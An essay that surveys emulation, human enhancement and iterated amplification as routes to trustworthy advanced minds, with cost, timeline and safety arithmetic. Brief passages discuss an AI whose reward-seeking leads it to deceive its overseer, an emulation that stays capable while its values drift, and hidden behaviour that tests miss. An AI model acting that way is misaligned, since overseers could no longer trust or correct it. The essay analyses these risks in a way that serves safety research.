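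The researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) presented one such plan at a Foresight workshop. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, the organiser of a discussion about the plan called it "huge if true" but had found that few people knew of it. The participants included Sandberg, who had helped organise the workshop, and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI. They discussed, among other topics, whether barcoding would delay the project. Barcoding gives each neuron its own molecular label, so that software can recognise the same cell in different slices of tissue.

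Other advocates favour "lo-fi" emulation, which would leave out much of the biology and use machine learning to fit a model to a person's brain activity and behaviour. This would need less scanning, and the emulation might run on far fewer chips. In a discussion of Eon's fly, one commenter argued that rough copies may be good enough because artificial networks still work after engineers delete connections or round off their numbers, and because brains evolved to cope with noisier parts than computers have. He also thought that individual neurons matter less in larger brains.

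Another commenter replied that rounding errors are mostly independent, so they tend to cancel out, whereas a mistake about one chemical signal would affect every neuron in the same direction, much as a tiny dose of LSD changes the whole mind. The first commenter answered that a mistake of that size would show up in a small dish of neurons, where researchers could find it cheaply. That seems right for large mistakes, but the ones that matter most for safety may be too small to notice in a dish.

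A third participant asked whether an emulation's abilities or its alignment would fail first as the copy gets less accurate. Developers would notice if the abilities failed first, because the emulation would be confused, but if its alignment failed first, they would have a capable emulation that talks like the person they chose and wants something else. No animal experiment has yet tested which is more likely to fail first.

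### What an hour of thought would cost

The most detailed estimate of running costs comes from the 2026 forum memo that called the safety case for emulation weak. Pulse Augur, a news aggregator, lists the memo under djbinder, its author's username on the forum LessWrong. The author worked with Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, and says that the ideas are the author's own but that Claude wrote most of the appendices. The detailed cost calculations are in those appendices, so the arithmetic is worth working through.

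A moderately detailed neuron model in the 2025 report needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations a second to run a human brain in real time. Adding long-term learning roughly doubles that. The simple version of the program updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, but cortical neurons fire only one to five times a second. Updating a synapse only when a signal arrives, and storing numbers less precisely, reduces the total to about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second.

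About 5,000 Nvidia H100s, a common type of AI chip, could do that much arithmetic. They could not hold the data. The current state of all the synapses takes about 3.5 petabytes, or 3.5 million gigabytes, and each chip holds 80 gigabytes:

3,500,000 / 80 ≈ 44,000 chips.

Deleting the weakest synapses might shrink the data to 2 petabytes or even 1. With rounding, that gives the memo's range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips and its central figure of 20,000. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works properly after such deletions, so the 40,000 figure is better supported than the 20,000 one.

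At $2 per chip per hour, an emulation costs $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The cost of an hour of thought also depends on its speed:

cost per hour of thought = (number of chips × $2) / speed relative to a human.

With 20,000 chips, an hour of the emulation's work costs $40,000 at human speed and $8,000 at five times human speed. The memo compares these figures with about $200 an hour for a senior professional, which makes the emulation 40 to 200 times as expensive. Over the full range of chip numbers, it is 20 to 400 times as expensive.

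Even this may be too generous, because it counts every hour as work. If an emulated person needs sleep and rest and works eight hours in 24, each working hour costs three times as much. The developers could avoid this by restarting the emulation each morning from a rested saved state, but it would then forget the previous day's work.

Five times human speed is near the limit for this hardware. The program simulates the brain in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and every chip must finish one step before any can begin the next. At five times human speed, the chips have 20 microseconds for each step, and the neuron calculations take about 11 of those. At ten times, they would have only 10 microseconds, which is too short for those calculations. Adding chips would help at first, but beyond a hundred times human speed, sending a message between chips would take up the whole step. At five times human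 speed, the six-month lead in Bostrom's example would be worth two and a half years of work rather than fifty thousand years.

There would also be few emulations. The memo uses a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s at the end of 2027. One percent of those could run 50 emulations. The chips needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

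Cheaper emulations are possible. The memo cites an estimate by Joe Carlsmith, a researcher on AI risk, that about 10¹⁵ operations a second might be enough to match what a brain does, several hundred times less than the memo's central figure. If the memory could shrink as much as the arithmetic, an hour would cost less than $100 and emulations would be cheaper than people. Reaching that cost would probably require training a compact network to reproduce the emulation's behaviour. The memo's author thinks this might work for the next few seconds of behaviour but doubts that it would capture how somebody's beliefs develop over years. A project that wanted the copy for its values would most need to preserve those long-term changes.

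### Arriving after AI

The memo forecasts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, so human emulation would come too late if Schons's dates are right. Advanced AI would speed up the remaining research, but some steps can't go much faster. Lab-grown neurons, for example, take one to three months to mature before they can be used in experiments. The memo allows three to twelve months for functionalization, two to four for testing the method on a mouse, and two to four for scanning a human. Most of these steps have to happen in sequence, so the total is 7 to 20 months if nothing goes badly wrong. A careful team might also want to test the method on monkeys before scanning a human.

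Whether a delay of a year or two is too long depends on how quickly AGI leads to superintelligence. If the transition takes five years, emulations could still arrive in time to advise on the later stages. The memo's summary gives a more pessimistic forecast than its schedule, with emulation arriving several years after AGI.

It also questions whether an emulation would be more trustworthy than an AI. Developers can examine a language model's internal states and will have spent far more effort testing and aligning it than they would an emulation. Slight errors in an emulation's learning rules could gradually change the person, much as long-term drug use can. Making the person more intelligent would be a much bigger change, with effects that are harder to interpret. The author thinks language models and living volunteers can already teach us most of what an emulation could about human values.

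The argument about examining internal states is weaker than it looks, because an emulation would also be software. Its developers could record every neuron, even if they understood the recordings no better than they understand a language model's activations. The person's past conduct is also evidence about the emulation if the copy is faithful, though faithfulness would be hard to show. Much of that conduct dates from before anyone had a reason to fake good behaviour for a test.

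High running costs also matter less if only a few emulations are needed, for important jobs. At $40,000 an hour, one emulation running all year costs about $350 million, so ten would cost $3.5 billion. A government could afford that for a panel of trusted overseers, but it could employ the living originals for almost nothing by comparison, and they would be only somewhat slower. An emulation is worth the extra money mainly if someone intends to make it more capable than its original.

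That would take time, which is why the memo's best case for emulation involves a global moratorium on further AI development. The author estimates what $100 million spent on emulation research now would contribute. It would bring emulation forward by only about 0.3 months, because AI systems would later redo most of the work. If emulations take 12 months to build and the moratorium is equally likely to collapse in any month, the money matters only if the collapse would have come during the time saved. The chance of that is at most

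0.3 / (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%.

The author uses 0.3%, then assumes a 10% chance that emulations are useful at all, a 10% chance of a moratorium in that case, and a fall of ten percentage points in existential risk (the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent disaster) if they arrive in time:

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.003 = 0.000003.

So spending $100 million would lower the risk by about three in a million. The author calls the calculation very stylised, and each of the 10% figures is a guess.

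The result depends heavily on when the moratorium begins. The memo assumes that AI is already good enough to help build an emulation in a year. If governments stopped AI development earlier, human scientists would need decades, and research done now would save them more time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that emulation would then take 20 years, that $100 million spent now would save two of them, and that the moratorium lasts 20 years on average. The same formula gives 24 / (2.718 × 240), or about 3.7%, which is twelve times the memo's figure. This is the best argument for funding the work today, but it requires a moratorium that lasts for decades.

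The memo gives less weight than Benson-Tilsen does to the risk that emulation research speeds up AI. It assumes that neuroscience as a whole accounts for about 3% of AI progress and that $100 million is about 7% of a year's relevant neuroscience spending. On those assumptions, spending that much would speed up AI by about 0.2% of a year, or less than a day. Benson-Tilsen's argument in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* is about research that makes serious progress, since he thinks solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem would be quite bad. An average from past neuroscience is a poor guide to that case. The memo's estimate is probably about right if the money achieves little, but then the money would also do little for emulation.

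## Making living people smarter: genes, drugs and brain-computer interfaces

Enhancing living people avoids the main difficulty of emulation, which is copying a brain. People who recommend it as a response to AI risk mostly want researchers smart enough to solve alignment, the problem of building an AI whose goals its makers would endorse.

### The call for enhanced researchers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wants the world to stop building more powerful AI and use the time to make people smarter, in the hope that much smarter people would solve alignment. His message to humanity is to "back off and augment" rather than back off and look for a clever theory. Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), reports that Yudkowsky suggests human intelligence amplification (HIA) as a main way, or the main way, to avoid extinction by AGI once the world has gained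 some time.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, explained in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023) why he doubts that present researchers would use a pause well. He argues that learning enough about an AI to direct it also teaches people how to make it more powerful, and he expects the gains in power to come first. Regulators cannot tell a real solution from a fake one without a mature science of AI. Any theory of how AI minds work also has to succeed the first time someone relies on it with a system strong enough to take over. Soares therefore recommends stopping and taking other routes to a transhumanist future, though his example is "uploading", his word for emulation, and not genes or implants.

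Smarter researchers would help with some of these obstacles more than others. They might judge rival theories better and foresee more of what could go wrong on a first attempt. But they would also find ways to make AI more powerful, so a halt would still be necessary.

Benson-Tilsen, who opposes emulation research, works on biological enhancement. In his survey, *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he proposes creating many people whose cognitive ability is seven standard deviations above the average. That would be an IQ of 205, since IQ tests are scaled to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 points. About one person in a trillion would have an IQ that high, so probably nobody alive does, and no test can measure it because there is no one to calibrate the test on. Benson-Tilsen chose seven because he thinks alignment involves philosophical problems beyond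 anyone now living, and because going further would add risk, but he doesn't show that six would be too few.

### Choosing among embryos

Parents can already buy a weak form of genetic enhancement. Companies screen embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF), mainly to lower the risk of disease, and some also predict intelligence. The procedure has four steps:

1. Doctors collect eggs from the mother and fertilise them in a laboratory.
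2. After several days, technicians take a few cells from each embryo and read their DNA.
3. Software adds up the small estimated effects of a great many genetic variants to give each embryo a polygenic score, a prediction of how it will turn out.
4. The parents choose an embryo, and the clinic transfers it to the womb.

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom analysed how much selecting embryos could improve cognition. Shulman was a research fellow at MIRI when he co-wrote the paper, according to MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), so interest in the idea at MIRI predates the current alarm about AI.

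The gain depends on how much a couple's embryos differ. The variance of IQ (the square of its standard deviation) is 15² = 225. Suppose that genes whose effects simply add up account for half of this. About half of that genetic variance lies between children of the same parents, because each child inherits a random half of each parent's genes. The standard deviation among the embryos is then

√(225 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 7.5 points.

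The expected gain from choosing the best of several embryos is the average number of standard deviations by which it exceeds their mean, multiplied by 7.5 points. The last column repeats the calculation for a score that explains only 12% of the variance in IQ, which lowers the usable standard deviation from 7.5 to about 3.7 points.

| Embryos to choose from | Best embryo, in standard deviations above the mean | Gain with perfect prediction | Gain with a 12% score |
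|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 points | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 points | 5.7 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 points | 9.2 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 points | 11.9 points |

Selecting from 1,000 embryos instead of 10 only about doubles the gain, and an ordinary IVF patient would be lucky to have 30.

The 12% comes from Benson-Tilsen, who cites an existing score that explains slightly more than that. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated from 2016 and 2017 research that common genetic variants explain at least a third of the variance in intelligence scores, which would limit the gain from choosing among ten embryos to about 9 points. A commenter at Aporia Magazine reported that the online calculator of Herasight, a screening company, gives about 7 points for the best of ten. That figure is a seller's own estimate, reported second-hand, and it assumes that the chosen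 embryo implants.

The real gain is probably smaller. Polygenic scores predict less well when parents use them to compare their own embryos, according to a report by the economist Patrick Turley and his colleagues, described in USC Dornsife's *Embryo selection aimed at ensuring health, intelligence of children scrutinized*. Part of a score's apparent accuracy across the population comes from differences between families. For example, parents with high scores tend to be better educated and may raise their children differently. Siblings share that advantage, so it doesn't help parents choose between embryos.

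*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical newsletter essay, simulates a choice among ten embryos on the assumption that genetic differences within families explain only 14% of the variance in IQ. Even selecting with perfect prediction would then gain about √(225 × 0.14 × 0.5) × 1.54 ≈ 6 IQ points. If a polygenic score that explains 12% of the variance keeps half its explanatory power among siblings, the gain from ten embryos falls to 4 points. Some couples will gain less because their best embryo doesn't implant.

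A gain of four to six IQ points might be worthwhile to a family, but it would not produce a scientist who can solve a problem that everyone else has failed to solve.

### Larger genetic changes and the wait for children to grow up

Iterated embryo selection would repeat the selection over several generations in the laboratory. Technicians would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs, combine these into new embryos and select again. Each round might take months, compared with decades for a normal human generation, and no child would be born until the end.

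The missing step is turning human stem cells into sperm and eggs. *Iterated embryo selection*, a forum article on the method, reports that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first birth from such cells in the mid-2030s. In surveys it cites, between 13% and 28% of the public approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that approval of IVF was similarly low before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and rose sharply afterwards.

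Benson-Tilsen considers editing the genes of stem cells and selecting individual chromosomes as alternatives. He thinks the main obstacle to all these methods is that scientists don't fully know how to reproduce the right pattern of epigenetic marks, the chemical marks on sperm and eggs that help determine which genes are active in the embryo. If scientists solve this problem, he expects the methods to be able to raise a genome's polygenic score by ten standard deviations. A score that explains a ninth of the variance in IQ has a correlation of √(1/9) = 1/3 with it, so the child's expected IQ would rise by a third as many standard deviations, or 3.3, which is 50 points.

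That is less than half of his goal of seven standard deviations. The rest would have to come from chance, or from parents who were already well above average. If these children varied around their new average as much as people do now, roughly one in 8,000 would reach seven, or about 120 in a million. But the estimate applies a score to genomes far outside the range where anyone has tested it. It also ignores that the score predicts less well within families. If the score explained only 6% of the variance, the same selection would add about 37 points.

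The children then have to grow up, and one born from an embryo selected today would be 25, perhaps finishing a doctorate, in the early 2050s. If iterated selection produces its first babies in the mid-2030s, they would reach that age around 2060. Under the emulation memo's forecast, AGI would arrive before either date.

Supporters reply that nobody should be sure AGI will come so soon, and that bringing a solution forward has value even if it is distant. Suppose that AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each year in which it hasn't already arrived, and that enhanced people make the world safe as soon as there are enough of them. Research that moves this from 50 years away to 40 then prevents a catastrophe if AGI would have come in the decade between. The chance of that is

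0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.13 − 0.08 = 0.05.

So the research would lower the risk by five percentage points, an enormous benefit. The benefit falls to one percentage point if the chance each year is 10%, and to about a hundredth of a point if it is 20%. The calculation also assumes that the enhanced people are certain to succeed. It supports spending some money on the genetic route, but anyone who expects AGI within ten years has to rely on a long halt, as Yudkowsky does.

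### Changing an adult brain

Enhanced adults could start work much sooner than children born from selected embryos, and they better suit Bostrom's idea of enhancing a mind that already has good motives. Researchers could choose adults whose conduct they already knew. An embryo has no motives yet, so anyone who selects one for high predicted intelligence has to rely on the child growing up decent, as most people do.

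Adult brains are much harder to change. An edit to a single stem cell or embryo passes to every cell in the body, whereas a treatment for adults has to get through the brain's protective barriers and edit billions of cells. In his survey, Benson-Tilsen adds that the editing tools damage DNA, that many cells would not receive the edits, and that many of the relevant genes act mainly while the brain is developing. His optimistic upper limit is a gain of two to three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. That is nearly as much as he expects from the genetic changes to children, but nobody has shown that even a small part of it is possible.

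Developers would also learn slowly. Geneticists can compare the genes and test scores of living people, but no similar data exist on the effects of altering an adult brain to make it cleverer. Each experiment might take years and yield one result per volunteer, and volunteers improve at intelligence tests just by practising. Animal trials could test safety but would reveal little about philosophical ability.

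Benson-Tilsen dismisses stimulants and other existing drugs that supposedly enhance cognition as too weak to matter. He is more interested in a hypothetical treatment based on signalling molecules, the chemicals that switch whole networks of genes on and off during development. A suitable treatment might restore some of a child's capacity for learning to an adult brain. He admits that he hasn't investigated whether this makes sense, that the side effects are unknown, and that some connections lost after childhood may be impossible to recover.

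Evolution also gives a general reason to doubt that a simple drug could make people much smarter. "Algernon's law", named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, holds that if a simple change to the brain would help people survive and reproduce, evolution would probably have made it already. Any easy improvement is therefore likely to have a drawback. But some drawbacks that mattered to hunter-gatherers no longer matter, such as a brain that burns more energy, because people with plenty of food can eat more.

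### Connecting brains to computers

Elon Musk, a co-founder of the implant company Neuralink, has argued for years that people should merge with AI to keep up with it. On this view, much of the difficulty is that people exchange information with computers slowly, by speaking, typing and reading.

The entrepreneur Jed McCaleb argues in *We have to Upgrade* (2023) that AGI is inevitable and that unenhanced humans will lose control soon after it arrives. He thinks alignment might work for a while but would probably be unstable, and that even an obedient AI would give awful people far more power to do awful things. He concludes that humans can have a good future only if they become superintelligent themselves, and he sees brain–computer interfaces as steps toward that.

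McCaleb estimated that upgrading people would take about 15 years and that humans had about six years of control left. On those figures, humans would lose control around 2029 and the upgrade would arrive around 2038. He called for more work on closing that gap. His worry about awful people also applies to enhancement, since an implant could make them more capable too. He therefore also wants technology that improves wisdom and heals trauma.

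Readers who answered him thought that even 15 years was too optimistic. One gave the estimate almost no chance, arguing that even if scientists already had a reliable way to make chimpanzees smarter, adapting and testing it for humans would take about 15 years. Another had begun a doctorate in neuroscience to work on enhancement. He came to think that large gains were 50 to 75 years away, partly because academic medicine supports treating disease but obstructs efforts to make healthy people better than normal. He left for machine learning and later AI safety.

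Current implants are far from anything McCaleb described. They help some paralysed people control a computer, which restores a lost ability but doesn't add to anyone's intelligence. Benson-Tilsen estimates that current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections and thinks a major effect on problem-solving would need more than a million. For comparison, about 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a human brain. Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record, so engineers cannot safely add a hundred times as many of the same kind.

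He argues that even with enough connections, programmers wouldn't know what the computer should do with the signals. He prefers connecting brain tissue to brain tissue, because neurons already organise themselves around signals from other neurons. About half of the human brain is white matter, the long-distance wiring, compared with about a tenth in rodents, which suggests that communication between regions matters for human thought. Artificial links between distant parts of one brain might therefore help, as might links between two people's brains, which might need a hundred times fewer connections. Both ideas are untested guesses about what limits human thinking.

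Shulman (2023), in *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'*, raised a more basic objection to interfaces as a safety strategy. He thinks people are limited more by how fast they think than by the bandwidth of their connection to a computer. Suppose a researcher spends 90% of her working time thinking and 10% reading and typing. A perfect link to her computer would save only that 10%, so she would work about 11% faster, while the AI she was trying to keep up with might improve several times over in a year.

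Shulman thinks enhanced humans could keep pace with AGI for no more than a few weeks or months. After that, a person joined to an AI would contribute almost none of their combined ability. McCaleb had imagined people becoming something like the amygdala of a larger artificial brain. A person in that position can want something without being able to tell whether the rest of the system is pursuing it.

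A faster connection would not give the AI the person's goals either, so it would not make an untrustworthy AI safer. Shulman pointed out that nobody should let an AI they don't trust read and write to human brains, and that an AI that wanted to help would understand what people meant from ordinary speech. Better judgment would have to come from changes in the person's own thinking, but much of the variation in human ability is due to early brain development, which an implant in an adult would come too late to affect.

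He saw two better uses for the technology. Modestly enhanced people might make wiser decisions about the first AGI systems, before those systems far surpassed everyone. And even an interface that didn't make anyone smarter might read minds well enough for the leaders of the United States and China to verify each other's honesty about an AI treaty.

### Whether smarter people would make AI safer

The forum post *Biological superintelligence* makes the most optimistic claim for enhancement, arguing that enhanced human brains would solve the alignment problem by avoiding it entirely, provided they came before AGI. However, its list of suitable brains includes neuromorphic AI, which wouldn't have any person's motives.

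The claim is more plausible for people with modest genetic changes. Benson-Tilsen argues that biological methods alter a normal human brain, so they carry much less risk of strange or distorted values than building an emulation from scratch. Skull size also limits how much these methods can raise intelligence, and a generation of gifted children would take decades to grow up, giving everyone else time to notice if something had gone wrong. That delay is part of why the genetic route is relatively safe, but it also makes the route nearly useless if AGI arrives early.

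Some critics find it inconsistent to fear opaque AI systems while welcoming people with an IQ of 300, who would be just as hard to inspect and would still crave status. Supporters answer that humans really care about one another to some degree, while nobody knows whether a well-behaved language model cares about people. This is a good reason to prefer a slightly enhanced person over an AI, but it is less reassuring about someone whose thinking has changed so much that our experience with ordinary humans no longer applies.

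Benson-Tilsen collected the objections to his own project in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026). Enhancement would speed up all research, but especially work that depends on difficult new ideas, which includes much of the theoretical work on making AI more powerful. This theoretical work attracts ambitious people who like puzzles, and governments would find it hard to regulate because it needs only small computers. Persuading voters and negotiating treaties depend more on patience and hard work, so enhancement would speed them up less. AI companies might also hurry to finish before enhanced people could stop them or replace them.

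He had partly answered this in the earlier essay, where he argued that extra intelligence should favour good outcomes because helping is usually harder than harming, as surgery takes more knowledge than wounding someone. Smarter AI researchers would also be more likely to recognise that their work could kill them, and the rest would find it harder to carry on if nearly everyone visibly cleverer than them condemned it. A richer and more inventive society would have less reason to gamble on AGI, because its own geniuses could be curing cancer.

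These replies depend on clever people reaching Benson-Tilsen's conclusion about AI. Many very intelligent people have heard the warnings and build AI anyway, for money, for status or because they disagree. He concedes that very intelligent people can still deceive themselves, though he thinks intelligence makes a clear, concrete danger harder to ignore.

He also uses Bostrom's "reversal test", in which anyone who opposes raising some quantity must say whether they would prefer to lower it. He argues that hardly anyone wants humanity to be less intelligent and that the present level is unlikely to be exactly the safest one, so raising it should probably reduce the risk. But a less intelligent humanity might take longer to invent AGI, so someone who thinks AGI means extinction could reasonably prefer lower intelligence.

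Another problem is unequal access. A minority might capture the technology, or its first recipients might begin to disregard everyone else's rules. Benson-Tilsen proposes making enhancement widely available, so that the law-abiding majority also becomes better at restraining the dangerous few. He thinks restricting it to morally good people would be unfair and largely impossible.

Wide access is probably the better policy, but it gives up the chance to select trusted minds, which made augmentation attractive. A project that enhanced a few carefully chosen adults would keep that advantage but concentrate power in them. An example Soares uses to explain why tests of AI are unreliable also applies here. Making Bob the mock dictator of a town, where the townspeople can still remove him, reveals little about what he would do with a real army.

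Side effects on character are harder to assess in advance. Drugs and brain stimulation can alter personality, and genes that raise test scores might also influence temperament. Intelligence tests measure only part of what a good alignment researcher would need, so parents who selected for IQ alone could neglect kindness or good judgment. Benson-Tilsen replies that parents could also select for mental and physical health. He offers this as partial compensation for the fact that a baby, unlike an adult volunteer, can't consent.

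Few people are working on any of this. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds projects on humanity's long-term future, planned to award $2 million to $4 million in a grant round for human enhancement and empowerment. The lower figure is 2% of Schons's estimate of the cost of emulating a fly.

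## Amplifying the human overseer with copies of an AI assistant

People can also become more capable by delegating work to assistants, without any change to their brains. Paul Christiano, a researcher at OpenAI in 2018, proposed training a safe and very capable AI on this principle. A person would oversee the AI's training with the help of copies of the AI, so the oversight would improve as the copies did.

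The scheme is usually called iterated distillation and amplification. Amplification makes an overseer (the person or system that judges an AI's work and supplies its training signal) more capable by giving it helpers. Distillation trains a faster model to reproduce a slower system's answers.

The enhanced system here is a person plus AI helpers, so the scheme has the same structure as augmentation and comes closest to the smarter organizations on Bostrom's list. Christiano doesn't seem to have drawn the link himself. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) cites *Superintelligence* only on the danger of an AI pursuing an imperfect substitute for what people want. The likeness is also limited, because the helpers are AI built from scratch and have to acquire the person's values in training, whereas the members of a human organization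 already have human values.

### How the loop works

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post summarising Christiano's scheme, begins with a trade-off. An AI trained to imitate people stays close to behaviour they understand, but it won't become much more capable than they are. Rewarding an AI for results can let it surpass people, but it will pursue whatever the reward measures, and an almost correct measure can still lead to disaster. Christiano wanted to exceed human ability while training each model only to match a trustworthy overseer.

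Each round of training has five steps:

1. A person, H, receives a question and splits it into smaller ones.
2. Copies of the current model, Mₙ, answer the smaller questions.
3. H combines their answers into a final answer. The system of H and the copies is written Amplify(H, Mₙ).
4. Developers train a new model, Mₙ₊₁, to give the same final answers by itself.
5. H receives copies of Mₙ₊₁ as helpers, and the next round begins.

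A critical post, *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, puts the whole loop in one line, which in this notation is

Mₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(H, Mₙ)).

In the 2018 version, the original model M₀ answers at random. H gets no useful help from it, so she can answer only the questions she could have answered alone. M₁ learns to answer those easy questions. With copies of M₁ to help, H can answer slightly harder questions, and M₂ learns to answer those.

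One reader of the guest post calculated how quickly the imitated team could grow. Suppose H always uses two helpers and M₀ is useless. M₁ then imitates one person, M₂ imitates H working with two copies of M₁, which makes three people, and M₃ imitates seven. Mₙ imitates a team of 2ⁿ − 1 people, which after 20 rounds is more than a million. The finished model has learned to predict what such a team would say, but it doesn't contain the team and may reach the answer in a completely different way.

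The guest post compares the scheme to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. A neural network suggested promising moves, a slow search explored where they led, and the network then learned to predict which move the search would choose, which improved the next search. The rules of Go determine who won, which gave AlphaGo Zero an outside standard to improve against. Amplification has no outside standard, because no rule can score something like an economic policy, so it relies entirely on H's judgment about which smaller questions to ask and what to conclude from the answers.

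### What has to hold in every round

The case for safety is an argument by induction. H starts with good motives, and two conditions then have to hold in every round:

- Amplification preserves alignment: if H and the copies of Mₙ are each trustworthy, so is the system they form together.
- Distillation preserves alignment: if that system is trustworthy, so is the model trained to match it.

The scheme also needs people who can keep improving their answers by delegating, no matter how hard the question is. Otherwise the result would be safe but not very capable.

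The argument is fragile because every one of its many steps must preserve alignment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each amplification and each distillation has a 99% chance of doing so. Twenty rounds contain 40 steps, and the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. At 99.9% per step, it is about 96%. These figures hold only if failures are independent and nobody repairs them. Repair gets harder after a failure because H relies on the corrupted model to check the next one.

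### One question, two levels of delegation

Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. An AI that imitates human planners would repeat their mistakes, and one that learns from results would wait about ten years for each result. The figures below are invented, but most of the subquestions come from Christiano and colleagues' example.

Suppose the choice is between trams and buses. H asks one copy of M₂ which would be more useful to passengers, another which would cost less, and a third what could go wrong with each.

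M₂ can answer the question about cost because H worked on similar questions with copies of M₁ in the previous round. She asked them what each design would cost to build, what it would cost to run, and how to weigh money spent now against money spent later. They answered that the trams would cost $900 million to build and $20 million a year to run, and the buses $300 million to build and $50 million a year to run. Over 30 years, the trams would cost $1.5 billion and the buses $1.8 billion, so the trams are cheaper.

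But that is true only if a dollar spent in 30 years counts as much as a dollar spent today. If future costs count for 5% less with each year of delay, the buses are cheaper, at about $1.07 billion compared with $1.21 billion for the trams.

When H asks M₂ which design costs less, she may hear only that the trams do. M₂ answers without consulting anyone, reproducing what H and her helpers would have concluded, including the judgment about how much the future matters. Christiano and colleagues hope that the model will learn such value judgments from H while it learns to estimate costs. If it learns them slightly wrong, she won't be able to tell from the short answer, though she could ask another copy what the answer assumed.

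### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five kinds of puzzle with definite answers:

- working out where an item ends up after the same shuffle has happened many times
- finding the value of a variable defined by a chain of other variables
- adding up the values of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern
- finding the shortest path through a network
- finding which tree a point belongs to in a collection of separate trees

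Instead of a person, a short program written by the researchers played the role of H and split each question by a fixed rule. For example, it split the question of where an item would be after 20 shuffles into where the item would be after 10, and where an item in that position would be after 10 more. It could also look up basic facts, such as the result of a single shuffle, which were always correct. A second model learned to imitate how the program split questions and produced the training data for the main model, so that a human expert in the same role would not be needed for every example.

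The researchers compared this with ordinary supervised learning, which trains the model directly on correct answers. Amplification needed slightly more training steps to solve the puzzles and about twice as much computing for each question. But supervised learning used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification used only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program that split the questions. That difference would matter a great deal if a person did the splitting instead.

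The result also eased a worry that errors would compound. A model that answers 99% of simple questions correctly will correctly answer a question that depends on five of them only about 95% of the time, and a question that depends on several of those even less often. In the experiment, the model kept training on the simple questions alongside the harder ones, so its accuracy on the simple questions rose, which improved its answers to the harder ones.

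The evidence that the method is safe is much weaker. A shuffle has one right answer and the program always split the question correctly, so the experiment could not test whether values would be lost or an overseer misled. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show whether people can split up interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy way they would do it. They also chose questions that already covered every subquestion the program would ask, which developers could not count on in practice. In OpenAI's announcement of the work, Christiano and Amodei called it preliminary and expected later versions to use human feedback.

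The experiment also trained the model to copy the amplified overseer's answers. Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important uses the model would instead be trained to maximise a reward learned from the overseer's judgments. One reader of the guest post thought that copying was safe, because it gives the model no incentive to do anything the overseer wouldn't do, but that maximising a reward was unsafe, because anything that won the overseer's approval would be rewarded, including deception.

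### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's replies

*Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018) explains why Yudkowsky thought the scheme would fail, and includes Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky's objections were not about the overseer's starting motives, since he was willing to hand Christiano or Shulman "the keys to the universe" and expected them to return the keys later. A commenter answered that nobody could prove they would, and that a policy of trusting people with the right opinions would encourage others to fake those opinions.

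Yudkowsky's main objection was that trustworthy parts don't necessarily make a trustworthy whole. Christiano had described a very large group of people who each work for a single day and pass messages to one another, without anyone seeing the whole task. Yudkowsky compared this to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules for manipulating symbols. The man cannot use the room to order the food he likes, because he doesn't know what the symbols mean. Similarly, decent people cannot make a plan decent if each carries out one step and none of them understands the plan.

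Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming that a system made of aligned parts is aligned. He thought a system becomes dangerous because something in it is searching for ways to achieve a bad goal. He wanted to start with weak agents that contain no such search, combine them without introducing one, and repeat. He agreed that even well-meaning workers might build a dangerous search by accident, in which case amplification would have failed.

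Another commenter said that pressure toward bad behaviour obviously exists, since even ordinary employees don't always do what their employers want. Christiano agreed that such pressures might arise: people might use powerful methods they couldn't control in order to keep up with rivals, some messages might spread through the group because they spread easily and not because they are true, and a worker might occasionally start pursuing a harmful plan. He believed there were plausible ways to deal with each of these problems, but he had not shown that they would work.

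#### Imperfect copies

Yudkowsky found one idea in the scheme exciting. An exact imitation of a good person would be as good as that person, so it would avoid a problem he called "X-and-only-X". Developers can easily check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but they would find it much harder to check that it doesn't also do something else, such as secretly use the computer's memory chips to send phone signals. A decent human programmer wouldn't add such a feature, so an exact imitation of her wouldn't either.

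Real copies will be inexact, and their safety depends heavily on how they differ from the original. Yudkowsky thought that a copy of Christiano that differed only in being five IQ points less intelligent would be nearly as safe as Christiano himself. A copy that people merely couldn't tell apart from a human would be much less safe, because it might do anything that people can't detect. He also argued that imitating a person exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, it is easier to build a program that beats a great Go player than one that imitates his play well enough to fool a scholar. The first AI able to imitate people exactly would therefore probably already be a superintelligence, and developers would need a way to trust it before they could begin amplifying the overseer.

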